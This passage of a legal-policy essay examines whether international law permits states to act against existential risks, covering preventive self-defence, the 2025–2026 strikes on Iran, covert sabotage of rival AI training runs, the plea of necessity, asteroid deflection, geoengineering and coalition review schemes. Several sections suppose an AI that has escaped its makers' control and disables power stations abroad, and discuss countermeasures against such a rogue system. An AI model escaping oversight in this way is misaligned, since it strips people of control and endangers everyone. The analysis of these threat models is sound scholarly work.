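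Roscini finds no basis for preventive self-defence in the text or the general practice of states. He would accept anticipatory force, if at all, only when an attack is unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. The Institute of International Law (2026), a body of leading international lawyers, repeated its 2007 view that only the Security Council may authorise force against a mere threat of attack. This fits the Charter's division between threats to the peace, which the Council handles, and armed attacks, which a state may answer alone. Scher and colleagues blur that division when they base Article XII on self-defence against a threat.

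### The *Nicaragua* judgment

The International Court of Justice set related limits in 1986. The United States had trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose own rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. The Court rejected that claim and found that the United States had broken the rules against force and intervention.

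In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a use of force is an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious enough. A government may commit one by sending armed bands across a border, but not merely by supplying rebels with weapons. On this view, some unlawful uses of force do not give the victim a right to use force in self-defence. The United States still disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

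The Court held that intervention is wrongful when one state coerces another over matters the other is free to decide, such as its political and economic system. Force is the most obvious kind of coercion. The Court added that no general rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself unless the state has accepted such a limit. A holdout could cite this passage to defend an AI project. But the judges had ordinary weapons in mind, and an AI that might kill everyone, including its owners, poses a different kind of danger.

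### From Osirak to the 2004 panel

All fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487](#), which condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter. The resolution also recognised the right of every state, "especially the developing countries", to peaceful technological and nuclear development, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council did not set an amount for the redress or impose sanctions, so the condemnation had few consequences for Israel. According to *On the State Department Memorandum*, the United States held that even the capacity to destroy another state was not a sufficient reason to attack.

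Twenty-one years later, the US government sought more freedom to strike first. The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*](#), part of its 2002 National Security Strategy, noted that lawyers had often required an imminent threat, such as an army visibly mobilising. It argued that this requirement must adapt to terrorists and rogue states, which do not attack that way. The strategy accepted action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack", as quoted in The Irish Times' *'We cannot let our enemies strike first'*](#). It also warned other nations not to use preemption as a pretext for aggression.

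The argument has some merit, because terrorists can attack without warning. But if nobody knows when or where an attack will come, it is often hard to know whether it will come at all. The warning to other nations gave no way to tell a pretext from a genuine fear. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*](#) objected that such a broad doctrine carried serious risks.

In September 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the General Assembly that its members were deeply divided over when force was appropriate. The panel he then appointed rejected unilateral preventive force in its 2004 report, *A more secure world*. It argued that a state with good evidence of a distant danger should take that evidence to the Security Council, and that if the Council refused to use force, there would still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment.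 It also argued that allowing one state to act alone would mean allowing every state to do so.

Existential threats challenge the panel's assumption about time more than any other part of its reasoning. If a superintelligence could emerge before the Council has finished debating, a state cannot return later with better evidence. But such threats also strengthen the panel's concern about precedent, because every government could claim to be acting for humanity.

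### The attacks on Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. In a letter to the Security Council four days later, Israel referred to defending its security but, as Just Security](#) noted, did not expressly mention Article 51. Defenders of the attack offered two legal grounds in JUSTICE](#). One was that Israel was still responding to missile and drone attacks by Iran and its proxies that had begun in April 2024. The other was that a nuclear attack was imminent, because Iran was close to being able to assemble a bomb and Israel had one last chance to prevent this.

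The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In a letter to the Council five days later, the US Mission to the United Nations (2025) called the strikes collective self-defence of Israel. The letter described decades of Iranian hostility and said it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would not use a nuclear weapon. It did not claim that Iran had one or had decided to attack with one. Iran's Mission to the United Nations (2025) called the justification legally unfounded.

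Many lawyers agreed with Iran on that point. The Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*](#) recounts that Marko Milanovic argued within hours that Israel's attack was almost certainly illegal. Lawfare's *Rebutting the Case for Israel’s June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense*](#) objected that Israel had spoken of saving future generations, which is a reason for a preventive attack. The Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen also doubted that the attack met the imminence test, but thought it could be lawful as part of a war that Iran had already joined through its proxies.

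### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In its letter of 10 March, the US Mission to the United Nations](#) again invoked self-defence and the defence of Israel. It also said the operation would protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, called the attack preemptive self-defence against an imminent threat in its *Legal Position* (2026). President Trump also said Iran had been about to attack first.

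In the US government's fullest explanation, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (April 2026), State Department legal adviser Reed Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that the conflict of June 2025 had never ended, because the ceasefire was a pause for talks and all sides had kept preparing to fight. In his view, a state already in a lawful conflict need not show again that force is necessary and proportionate.

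*On the State Department Memorandum* replies that Trump had declared the war officially over in June 2025, and that the State Department later listed it among the wars he had ended. More importantly, the memo confuses two bodies of law. The rules on how to treat prisoners and civilians can apply after very minor fighting, even the capture of one soldier, but the existence of a conflict does not show who was entitled to start it. Omani mediators had expected talks to continue the following week, so it is hard to argue that force was the only option left.

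Shany and Cohen, who had defended the 2025 attack, thought the new one harder to justify. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they noted that the ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting and that by all accounts the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. They found a broad consensus among international lawyers that the new attack was unlawful. The Institute of International Law also condemned it, but added that this did not excuse Iran's own violations.

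Governments were much less critical. Canada and Australia supported the attack. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand avoided the legal question but backed the attack's aims. Belgium's foreign minister said the operation did not comply with the law but was justified for global security. Spain and then Italy said it was illegal, and France criticised it. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both it and Iran's retaliation.

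### Has practice changed the rule?

States can change customary law by acting differently, but only if they and others come to believe that the law permits the new conduct. There is little evidence that states believe this about preventive attacks. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the attack on Iran under international law would have little effect, which is not a claim that it was lawful. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* suggests that some allies kept quiet because they feared the United States. Shany and Cohen](#) think many also sincerely regarded Iran as a danger and the Security Council as useless. Neither explanation shows that these allies believed the law permitted the attack, so neither establishes a new legal rule.

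The attackers' own arguments also support the rule against preventive attacks. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court held that a state that breaks a rule but claims one of its exceptions tends to confirm the rule. The United States claimed in 2026 that it was defending itself in an existing conflict, not that every state may attack a distant danger. It would be unlikely to welcome that broader claim from China or Russia.

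Shany and Cohen see signs that states may revive the older idea of a right to self-preservation. Nineteenth-century lawyers held that a state's survival came before its other duties, and governments used this to justify preventive strikes and interference in their neighbours' politics. The idea may survive in some form, because in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Shany and Cohen consider its revival dangerous because any government could abuse it.

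The rule has therefore probably not changed, though there is some pressure to read "imminent" more broadly. But powerful states can now break the rule with less criticism. In 1981 the United States joined a unanimous condemnation of Israel for destroying one reactor, but in 2026 several US allies supported a far larger attack.

The Iranian cases would be weak precedents for bombing an AI laboratory even if lawyers accepted them. Both relied heavily on a history of violence between Iran and Israel or the United States. An attacker could not cite such a history against a country whose only offence was building dangerous AI.

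### Is building an AI an armed attack?

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*](#), Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that Chinese AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States. The International Court of Justice's treatment of nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. In 1996 the court declined to call mere possession of them an unlawful threat, so possessing an AI, or trying to build one, can hardly be an attack. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*](#), argues that international law needs to pay more attention to disruptive military technology while it is still in development. Until it does, states have few legal grounds for objecting to such projects.

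If a project is merely careless, even the middle reading of Article 51 does not allow a strike, however close the disaster, because nobody is planning an attack. But suppose the government has ordered its AI to disable a rival's nuclear submarines tomorrow. Disabling them would probably be serious enough to count as an armed attack, and the rival could lawfully strike the data centre first if nothing else would work.

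In another version, the system has already escaped and is shutting down power stations abroad. The harm resembles an armed attack, but no state has ordered it. Lawyers disagree about whether self-defence covers attacks by non-state groups, and an escaped AI isn't even a group of people. If the host government could not stop the system, the affected states would have a strong claim to act. But if the system were superintelligent, bombing the data centre might no longer help.

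The law is therefore most permissive when a human enemy plans to use the AI as a weapon or when the disaster has already begun. It does not permit force in the case that worries Yudkowsky and Bostrom most, a careless project that can still be stopped. They could fairly call this a gap in the law, but the general ban on force still applies where there is no exception.

### Covert sabotage

Corn and Jensen doubt that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would be a use of force, and they cannot identify a rule that makes every act of cyber sabotage unlawful. The ban on intervention is a greater obstacle, though they think whether it applies depends mainly on the saboteur's intent. Corrupting data to dictate China's choices could be unlawful coercion, but a carefully limited operation might break no rule. Other lawyers hold that damaging a computer in another country is enough to violate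 that country's sovereignty.

This distinction creates a problem for MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that hackers could quietly degrade a rival's training run, which may slow the project without obviously coercing anybody, provided the rival never learns of it. But deterrence works only if the rival knows that sabotage will follow and changes its policy as a result, and the more effectively a threat changes the rival's policy, the more it looks like prohibited intervention.

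Attacks on cooling systems and power plants are more likely to count as force, and one that cut off a city's electricity could even be an armed attack. Many lawyers consider a comparable attack, the Stuxnet worm, to have been a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. Governments may prefer to keep the question open because they want to use similar methods themselves.

### Is sovereignty conditional?

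One reply to the sovereignty objection is that a state keeps its rights only while it meets its responsibilities. This idea gained support after other countries failed to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994, and after NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Supporters of the Kosovo campaign called it illegal but legitimate. In 2005, UN members accepted a "responsibility to protect" people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a government manifestly fails to protect its people from these crimes, other states may act through the Security Council.

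Recklessness with AI is not on that list, though the principle could extend to it. If a ruler loses the protection of sovereignty by murdering his own citizens, it seems odd that he should keep it while risking everyone's lives. This is a serious moral argument for some kind of intervention, but not necessarily for intervention by any state that chooses to act.

States have been reluctant to take that further step even to stop massacres. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* finds wide support for military action under the doctrine only when the Council authorises it, as it did in Libya in 2011. The civil war that followed made the doctrine less popular. The United Kingdom is one of very few states that claim a right to act without authorisation, and it requires the force to be limited to what an urgent humanitarian need demands. If most governments reject unilateral force to stop a massacre already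 under way, they are unlikely to accept it to prevent deaths that experts only predict.

The African Union's members agreed in advance, in Article 4(h) of its founding act, that the union may intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. A similar clause could strengthen an AI coalition's claim to a right to intervene in its own member states, but not in a state that never joined.

### Harm across borders

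Another reply is that sovereignty never included a right to harm other countries. In the early twentieth century, sulphurous fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The *Corfu Channel* judgment supports a broader duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to violate the rights of other states.

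A government that risked everyone's life would plausibly breach this duty, although a forecast of extinction could not meet the *Trail Smelter* standard of proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) tries to solve this problem with the precautionary principle, which it considers established international law. The principle would require states to cooperate, and to act against potentially severe dangers to health even when the evidence about their likelihood is inconclusive. If this is right, a state may already have a legal duty to regulate dangerous AI.

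But a state's breach of duty does not give its neighbours a right to bomb it. In the Trail smelter case, Canada paid compensation and the tribunal set conditions for running the smelter, which stayed open. Albania had also breached its duty, and the Court still ruled against Britain's minesweeping. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* itself relies on human rights tribunals for enforcement. These remedies are adequate for fumes, since money can replace a crop, but they would be useless after an extinction. The reply therefore does show that states need some stronger remedy before the harm occurs. A state without Security Council approval might plead necessity, but that plea does not clearly permit force.

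### The last chance to act

The most direct challenge to the *Caroline* test is that a state's right to use force should depend on whether it still has time to defend itself, not on how soon the attack will come. Rubinstein's memo argues that self-defence cannot require a country to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to act comes before that government gets the weapon. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* lists Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia as supporters of a last-chance reading. This reading seems even better suited to superintelligence, since the last chance to stop such a system may come before it exists.

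The reading has a good rationale, but it leaves out the most important question, which is whether the attack would ever have come. A closing window means only that a government must act now if it is going to act at all. Völkerrechtsblog](#) therefore adds two conditions. The other government must have irrevocably committed itself to attacking, and there must be no peaceful way left to stop it. Völkerrechtsblog found no evidence that Iran met the first condition in June 2025. A careless AI developer could never meet that condition, because it does not intend to attack anyone.

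A supporter could argue from the near certainty of disaster instead of from intention. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard partly support this by suggesting that advanced AI could forecast threats years ahead. A state in 2021 might then show that a danger due in 2029 would leave it no alternative. They concede that the law does not generally allow this. Roscini doubts that anyone could translate necessity and proportionality into computer code. For superintelligence, the forecast would also have to cover a technology that has never existed, which makes near certainty especially hard to establish.

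A state can also face more than one "last chance" to act. Israel's defenders said that it faced one in June 2025. According to Shany and Cohen, it appeared to claim another in February 2026, on the grounds that Iran was moving its programmes to sites that bombs could not reach. Both claims could be true if Iran was rebuilding, but then this reading permits a new war whenever a rival recovers. Two countries racing to build superintelligence could each believe that its last chance was about to pass, and under this reading both could lawfully strike first.

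## Acting alone without attacking anyone

A state can act against some dangers without attacking anyone, for example by pushing an asteroid off course or burning the oil in a wrecked ship before it reaches the shore. Many people who reject preventive war would let a state do such things alone if nobody else could act in time. The state may still break a treaty, or expose people in other countries to a risk they never accepted. It cannot claim self-defence under Article 51, which requires an armed attack. Its best legal argument is the plea of necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to guard an essential interest against grave and imminent peril.

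### The plea of necessity

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the plea of necessity in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice accepts their main conditions for the plea as customary law. Unlike self-defence, necessity does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes the state that suffers the breach as "less imperilled", so judging the plea in effect means comparing the dangers to the two states.

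The state must meet six conditions:

1. The interest it protects must be essential. The interest may belong to the state itself or to the international community as a whole, so the survival of humanity qualifies.
2. The peril must be grave and imminent, and the evidence must establish it. Fear that something might happen is not enough.
3. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect the interest. If the state has a lawful alternative, including cooperation with others, it must use it even if it costs more.
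4. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community.
5. The obligation must not rule out the plea. Some of the laws of war do, because governments wrote them for emergencies.
6. The state must not have contributed substantially to the emergency.

The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of these conditions in 1997, in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, then abandoned its share of the work because it feared environmental damage. The judges accepted the plea of necessity in principle but ruled against Hungary because it could have dealt with the risks by other means and had helped bring the situation about. They added that the state in danger is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions.

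The Court also held that a distant peril can count as imminent once it is certain and inevitable. This standard is easier to meet than the *Caroline* test. If astronomers were sure today that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2060, the peril would already count as imminent. The ruling is less useful to people who fear superintelligence, because experts disagree about whether the disaster would happen at all. The Commission tolerates some scientific uncertainty, but only if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

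Under Article 26, necessity also cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside even by agreement. The ban on aggression is one of these. In 1914 the German chancellor defended the invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg with the words "necessity knows no law", and if necessity could excuse invasions, the ban would have little force. The Commission also excluded the rules on force from Article 25 because they have their own exceptions. A coalition therefore cannot plead necessity for bombing a data centre. Necessity might excuse corrupting a training run if doing so violated another state's sovereignty without amounting to force, but the saboteur would still have to meet the other conditions.

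A successful plea only suspends the obligation, which applies again as soon as the peril has passed. Article 27 leaves open whether the state must pay for the damage it has done. During the drafting, one member thought it "indispensable that the innocent State should be indemnified", according to the record of the International Law Commission's *1618th Meeting* (1980). Bostrom's proposal to compensate the people of an attacked country rests on the same idea. The idea is easier to apply when no country has been attacked, because nobody has to decide first whether the injured state deserved what happened.

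### The *Torrey Canyon*

On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a supertanker carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, outside British territorial waters. It had a Liberian flag, a Bermudian owner and an Italian crew. Rares (2017) recounts in *Ships that Changed the Law* that a British navy minister at first said there was "no question" of deliberately destroying the ship. The owner's Dutch salvage experts thought they could save it, while the Royal Navy sprayed toxic detergents on the oil.

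The ship broke in two on 27 March. The next day British forces attacked it with bombs, rockets, petrol and napalm to burn the remaining oil. About a quarter of the bombs missed, and high tides put out the flames, so the aircraft came back the following morning.

The bombing probably achieved little. According to Rares, almost all the oil had leaked by the time the ship broke up, and it fouled 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy. The shipping lawyer Patrick Griggs, in *Extending the Frontiers of Liability*, writes that the government ordered the attack in a "mistaken belief" about what it would do. The owner's lawyers claimed that the bombs had released most of the oil, but if Rares is right, the ship had little left to release or burn.

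No government protested Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*. Britain offered no legal justification, stressing instead that the danger was extreme and that everything else had failed. But its lawyers were aware of the legal risk, and in the week of the bombing they spoke with solicitors for the owner and insurers about liability for setting the ship on fire, according to Hansard's *Torrey Canyon*, a parliamentary record.

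Article 25 did not exist yet, but Britain would probably have met most of its conditions. Oil was already coming ashore, attempts to save the ship had failed, and Liberia lost only a wreck. BP, which the British government partly owned, had chartered the tanker, but chartering a ship that its captain then ran aground is hardly a substantial contribution to the emergency. The hardest condition to meet would have been that bombing was the only way to protect the coast, because it is doubtful that bombing protected the coast at all.

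### Law after the event

Britain then asked for new rules. In May 1967, officials from 16 countries met in London at a special session of the UN's shipping agency (Reuters, 1967). The matters for review included how far a threatened state could act outside its own waters, even against the interests "of a flag government" (quoted in *The Law of Wreck*). In November 1969, governments adopted the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, which came into force in 1975.

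The convention allows a coastal state to act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after an accident at sea. The state must first consult the ship's flag state, unless the matter is extremely urgent, and must do its best to avoid any risk to human life. It must pay compensation for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. If the parties cannot settle a dispute, any of them can insist on conciliation and then arbitration. A 1973 protocol extended these rules to other harmful substances, according to the International Maritime Organization's summary, *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*.

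The proportionality test is unusually good. It requires the state to consider how large and how probable the damage would be if it did nothing, how likely its measures are to work, and what damage they may cause. These are close to the three quantities that determine whether force lowers an existential risk. MIRI's Article XII contains no such guidance.

Supporters of unilateral action can fairly say that Britain's bombing improved the law. The existing rules had left a gap, Britain acted without permission, and other states then agreed that a state in its position should be able to act. But the new treaty also limited what the next government could do. It gave no right to act against warships or other ships on government service, and a state's own AI project is more like one of those than like the tanker Britain bombed.

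Acting first does not reliably change the law. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas because it believed that overfishing threatened the halibut there. Spain and the European Union protested, and Canada later agreed to repeal its regulations for Spanish and Portuguese ships in the area. Like Britain, Canada had a respectable motive in conservation, but it acted against a working ship whose government objected. Existential threats also leave less room to learn from mistakes than oil spills like Britain's do, because nobody would be left to study a failed attempt to prevent extinction.

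### Deflecting an asteroid

The asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres wide, and another of that size could end humanity. In 2022 the US space agency, NASA, crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that threatened nobody, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. That method might be too weak for a much larger asteroid or one discovered late, but a nuclear explosion close to the asteroid's surface could push far harder.

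Two treaties are obstacles to using a nuclear device against an asteroid. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth or station them in space, though a lawyer could argue that a device flying straight to an asteroid is neither in orbit nor stationed anywhere. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is harder to avoid, because it bans any nuclear explosion in space, whatever the purpose. It binds the United States and Russia, but China never joined.

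For a 10-kilometre asteroid on a certain collision course, the plea of necessity is about as strong as it can be. Astronomers can calculate the danger years ahead, and no government caused it. The main difficulty is that the plea requires the state to have no other way to prevent the impact. With ten years' warning, a state would have time to ask the other parties to the treaties for their consent, or the Security Council for its approval, so it could not launch without asking first. If a rival refused for political reasons until the last useful launch date, the plea would be very hard to reject.

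Deflection can also move the danger from one country to another. Mission planners would usually speed up or slow down the asteroid slightly, so that it crossed the Earth's path when the Earth was elsewhere. For a small change in speed Δ*v* made a time *t* before the impact, the asteroid's position along its orbit shifts by roughly

3 × Δ*v* × *t*.

Changing an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres per second ten years before its predicted impact shifts its position on that date by about 19,000 kilometres, which is normally enough to miss the Earth. If the mission achieved only a third of that, the asteroid could still hit, but thousands of kilometres from the original impact point.

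For an asteroid that would kill everyone, this shift wrongs nobody, since the people at the new point of impact would have died anyway. A smaller asteroid is a much harder case. In February 2025 astronomers briefly gave 2024 YR4, an asteroid around 60 metres wide, a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It could have destroyed a city, and the possible points of impact ran from the Pacific across Africa to South Asia. Further observations soon removed nearly all the risk. If they had confirmed an impact in the Atlantic, and an American mission had fallen short and moved the point of impact to Nigeria, the United States would have seriously impaired Nigeria's most essential interest. The plea is therefore stronger for an existential threat than for a local one.

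Drube and Harris's *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense* asks who at the UN could authorise a deflection mission, and whether a state defending itself would need authorisation at all. They raised these questions for the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum of space agencies, which endorsed a legal report in 2020. The report examines duties to warn and to act, liability and decision-making. SMPAG's *Planetary Defence* (2021) says in a summary for the UN that the report's conclusions are those of the group's members and not their governments. Leiden Law Blog's *Impact of an asteroid on Earth* says the report gives "some initial answers" on whether a state may use a weapon in space against an asteroid and what follows if the mission fails.

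A state that fears ruinous claims if its attempt fails may decide not to try. Under a 1972 treaty, a state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. It is unclear whether this covers damage from an asteroid that the state has diverted. *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (2023) described the legal and political environment as still inadequate. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing now, while nobody knows which country the next asteroid will threaten, to share the cost of a good-faith attempt that fails.

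### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur compounds into the stratosphere, where they would form reflective droplets. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines also sent sulphur into the stratosphere, and it cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

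Stratospheric aerosol injection would be cheap. In *The Cost of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection through 2100* (2020), Wake Smith estimated that it would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. Roughly twenty governments spend more than that on their armed forces. A country suffering deadly heatwaves could find the price attractive, especially if it no longer expected others to cut their emissions.

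When one country can cheaply supply a public good for everyone, the country that wants the most of it decides how much all the others get. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem in a 2015 paper on how to govern geoengineering. When a public good is expensive, by contrast, each country hopes to ride free on the efforts of others, so the world gets too little of it. The unilateralist's curse is similar to the free-driver problem, but it comes from errors of judgement, whereas a free driver may be right about its own interests.

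Suppose five equally large countries want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 degree of cooling. Each country suffers one unit of harm for every tenth of a degree of cooling below what it wants, and three units for every tenth above.

| Cooling | Who would choose it | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | The country that wants none | 22 |
| 0.2 degrees | A three-quarters majority | 20 |
| 0.4 degrees | A simple majority | 26 |
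| 1 degree | The free driver | 84 |

The free driver's choice is far worse than no geoengineering. It would still be worse, by 28 to 22, if too much and too little did equal harm. Weitzman's remedy was a vote with a special majority. Let *a* be the harm from a little too much cooling and *b* the harm from a little too little. More cooling reduces the total harm only if the share of countries that want it is greater than

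*a* / (*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the formula gives three-quarters. It assumes that countries vote honestly and that the free driver accepts defeat, though like any holdout it might refuse.

Real countries would disagree about rainfall as well as temperature. Reflecting sunlight reduces evaporation and therefore rainfall, but unevenly. In climate simulations by Jim Haywood and colleagues (2013), releasing particles only in the northern hemisphere caused drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, while releasing them only in the southern hemisphere made the Sahel greener. It would be hard to prove that spraying caused a particular drought, so the victims might struggle to get compensation. A programme could also be blamed for a natural drought.

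Stopping suddenly would be dangerous too. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a programme had been offsetting one degree of warming, most of that degree could return in about a decade, roughly four times as fast as the world is warming now. A rival might cause this by bombing the aircraft to protect its own rainfall. Other countries could prevent the rapid warming by keeping spare aircraft ready, but they would then be maintaining a programme they had opposed.

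Necessity is a weak legal defence for unilateral geoengineering. Climate change is a grave and well-established peril, though probably not an existential one. But governments can still cut emissions and adapt, and Article 25 rules out the plea when there are alternatives, even expensive ones. The largest emitters also helped to cause the emergency, which counts against them. A low-lying island state would have a far stronger plea than the United States or China, but far less money to pay for a programme. Necessity also excuses a breach only while the emergency lasts, whereas geoengineering might have to continue for generations because stopping is dangerous.

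As of October 2026 no government appears to have begun such a programme, and no treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering. A 1977 treaty bans only hostile uses of environmental modification, so it would not cover a well-intentioned programme. Members of the UN's biodiversity convention asked governments in 2010 to refrain from large-scale geoengineering, but the request is not binding and the United States is not a member. In 2024 the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up a group of experts to study the subject. Private companies may act before governments do. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles.

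### Measures against a rogue AI

A superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control and spread round the world would resemble an asteroid in that no government would be directing it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for RAND, examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system.

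He finds none of them reliable. The pulse's effect is highly uncertain, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The internet has so many separate routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and a partial one would still disrupt essential services. The hunting tools don't exist yet and could themselves escape control. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

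The AI would be the only intended target, but people everywhere would suffer the damage. A hospital in Kenya could lose power because the US government acted against a system built in California. The United States could answer, as in the case of the large asteroid, that everyone would otherwise die. It would have to show that this was true and that the measure would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to fight back. If an American company had built the system under weak regulation, other states could also argue that the US government had contributed to the emergency by omission, which was part of the case against Hungary. The nuclear option would probably also count as force, so it belongs in this section only because it has no enemy state.

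### What remains of the sovereignty objection

The most serious part of the objection to acting alone does not apply when a state uses no force. The act need not kill anyone, and it gives the affected state no right to fight back, so a mistake is much less likely to start a war. The precedent is also safer, since letting every coastal state burn wrecked tankers would probably lead, at worst, to some unnecessary fires.

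The objection about consent still applies, but its strength depends on who would suffer if the act went wrong. Liberia had little reason to object in 1967. People threatened by a huge asteroid could reasonably demand a say in how a foreign power deflected it, but few would want the deflection stopped because nobody had asked them. Most of the objection still applies to solar geoengineering, which would give billions of people a climate chosen by a government they cannot remove, for longer than most of them will live. Chad could not switch it off, just as Nigeria could not bomb an American laboratory.

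The absence of an attack is therefore a poor test of whether a state respects others. A government that raced to build superintelligence because it trusted itself more than its rivals would also be acting alone without attacking anyone. It would be a free driver, and countries that wanted no superintelligence would have at least as strong a complaint as countries whose skies had been altered against their wishes.

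## The middle position: coalitions bound by rules and held to account

Some political theorists would let a coalition use force without the UN Security Council's approval, provided it argued its case to other states beforehand and accepted penalties for its mistakes afterwards. They would not leave the decision to the Council alone, because a veto can protect a project that endangers everyone, or to a single state, because a government that acts alone answers to nobody if it is wrong. The UN Charter does not allow coalitions to use force in this way, so the theorists are proposing new rules.

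### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

The most detailed plan comes from a philosopher and a political scientist, Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*. They start from the basic rights of all people, including those in the country under attack. In their view, preventive force can be justified if somebody is planning a wrongful act that would suddenly violate human rights on a massive scale, but only within institutions that protect weak countries from unjustified attacks. Their scheme has six steps:

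1. The states that want to attack sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, accepting the rules in advance.
2. They present their evidence to the Security Council.
3. If the Council blocks them, they may take the case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own rules for hearings and reviews.
4. After the attack, an impartial body investigates whether each side's earlier statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
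5. If the attack was unjustified, the attackers face penalties. They may have to pay compensation, and they lose much of their control over any territory they occupy.
6. If it was justified, the states that opposed it may have to help pay for reconstruction or keep the peace.

By comparison, Article 51 of the Charter only requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report its own actions, and attaches no penalty to a bad report. MIRI's Article XII provides for an outside review, but the United States and China could each veto the findings.

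A powerful state might promise to pay compensation and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it put the money in escrow before the attack. Their proposal resembles the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States, which set aside Iranian money to pay American claims. But the United States had already frozen Iran's assets, and no institution has comparable control over American or Chinese money.

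A permanent member could also veto the inquiry into its own attack. To prevent this, the Council would agree beforehand to treat votes on the inquiry and its penalties as procedural, so that any nine of its fifteen members could approve them. But a permanent member can normally veto the decision to call a vote procedural, so all five would have to give up that veto before knowing which of them would need it.

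### A correct attack and a mistaken one

Suppose a coalition suspects the country with the disused mine of secretly training a dangerous AI there. It shows the Security Council its satellite images and the smuggler's account, but one permanent member vetoes action. A group of democracies spends two weeks questioning the evidence, then approves a raid. The coalition puts $2 billion in escrow and bombs the mine, killing 40 people.

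In the first version, investigators find thousands of chips, records of an illegal training run, and messages in which officials discuss how to hide it. The investigators conclude that the attackers described the evidence accurately and used no more force than they needed. The attackers get their money back, and the state that cast the veto may have to help repair the local power grid.

In the second version, the mine really is a medical research centre. The victims' families receive compensation from the escrow account. The investigators ask whether the mistake was reasonable, so attackers who admitted their doubts about the smuggler should fare better than those who hid them. The 40 people are still dead, but other governments now know how far to trust that coalition's intelligence.

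The inquiry works well for questions about chips and documents, but it cannot establish whether the AI would have killed everyone. Finding a hidden cluster would not confirm a forecast that the project had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and experts who disagreed about that forecast before the raid would probably still disagree afterwards.

The scheme also reviews decisions only after somebody has attacked.

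| Decision | The project would have caused extinction | The project was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition attacks in time | States that opposed the attack may have to pay | The attackers pay |
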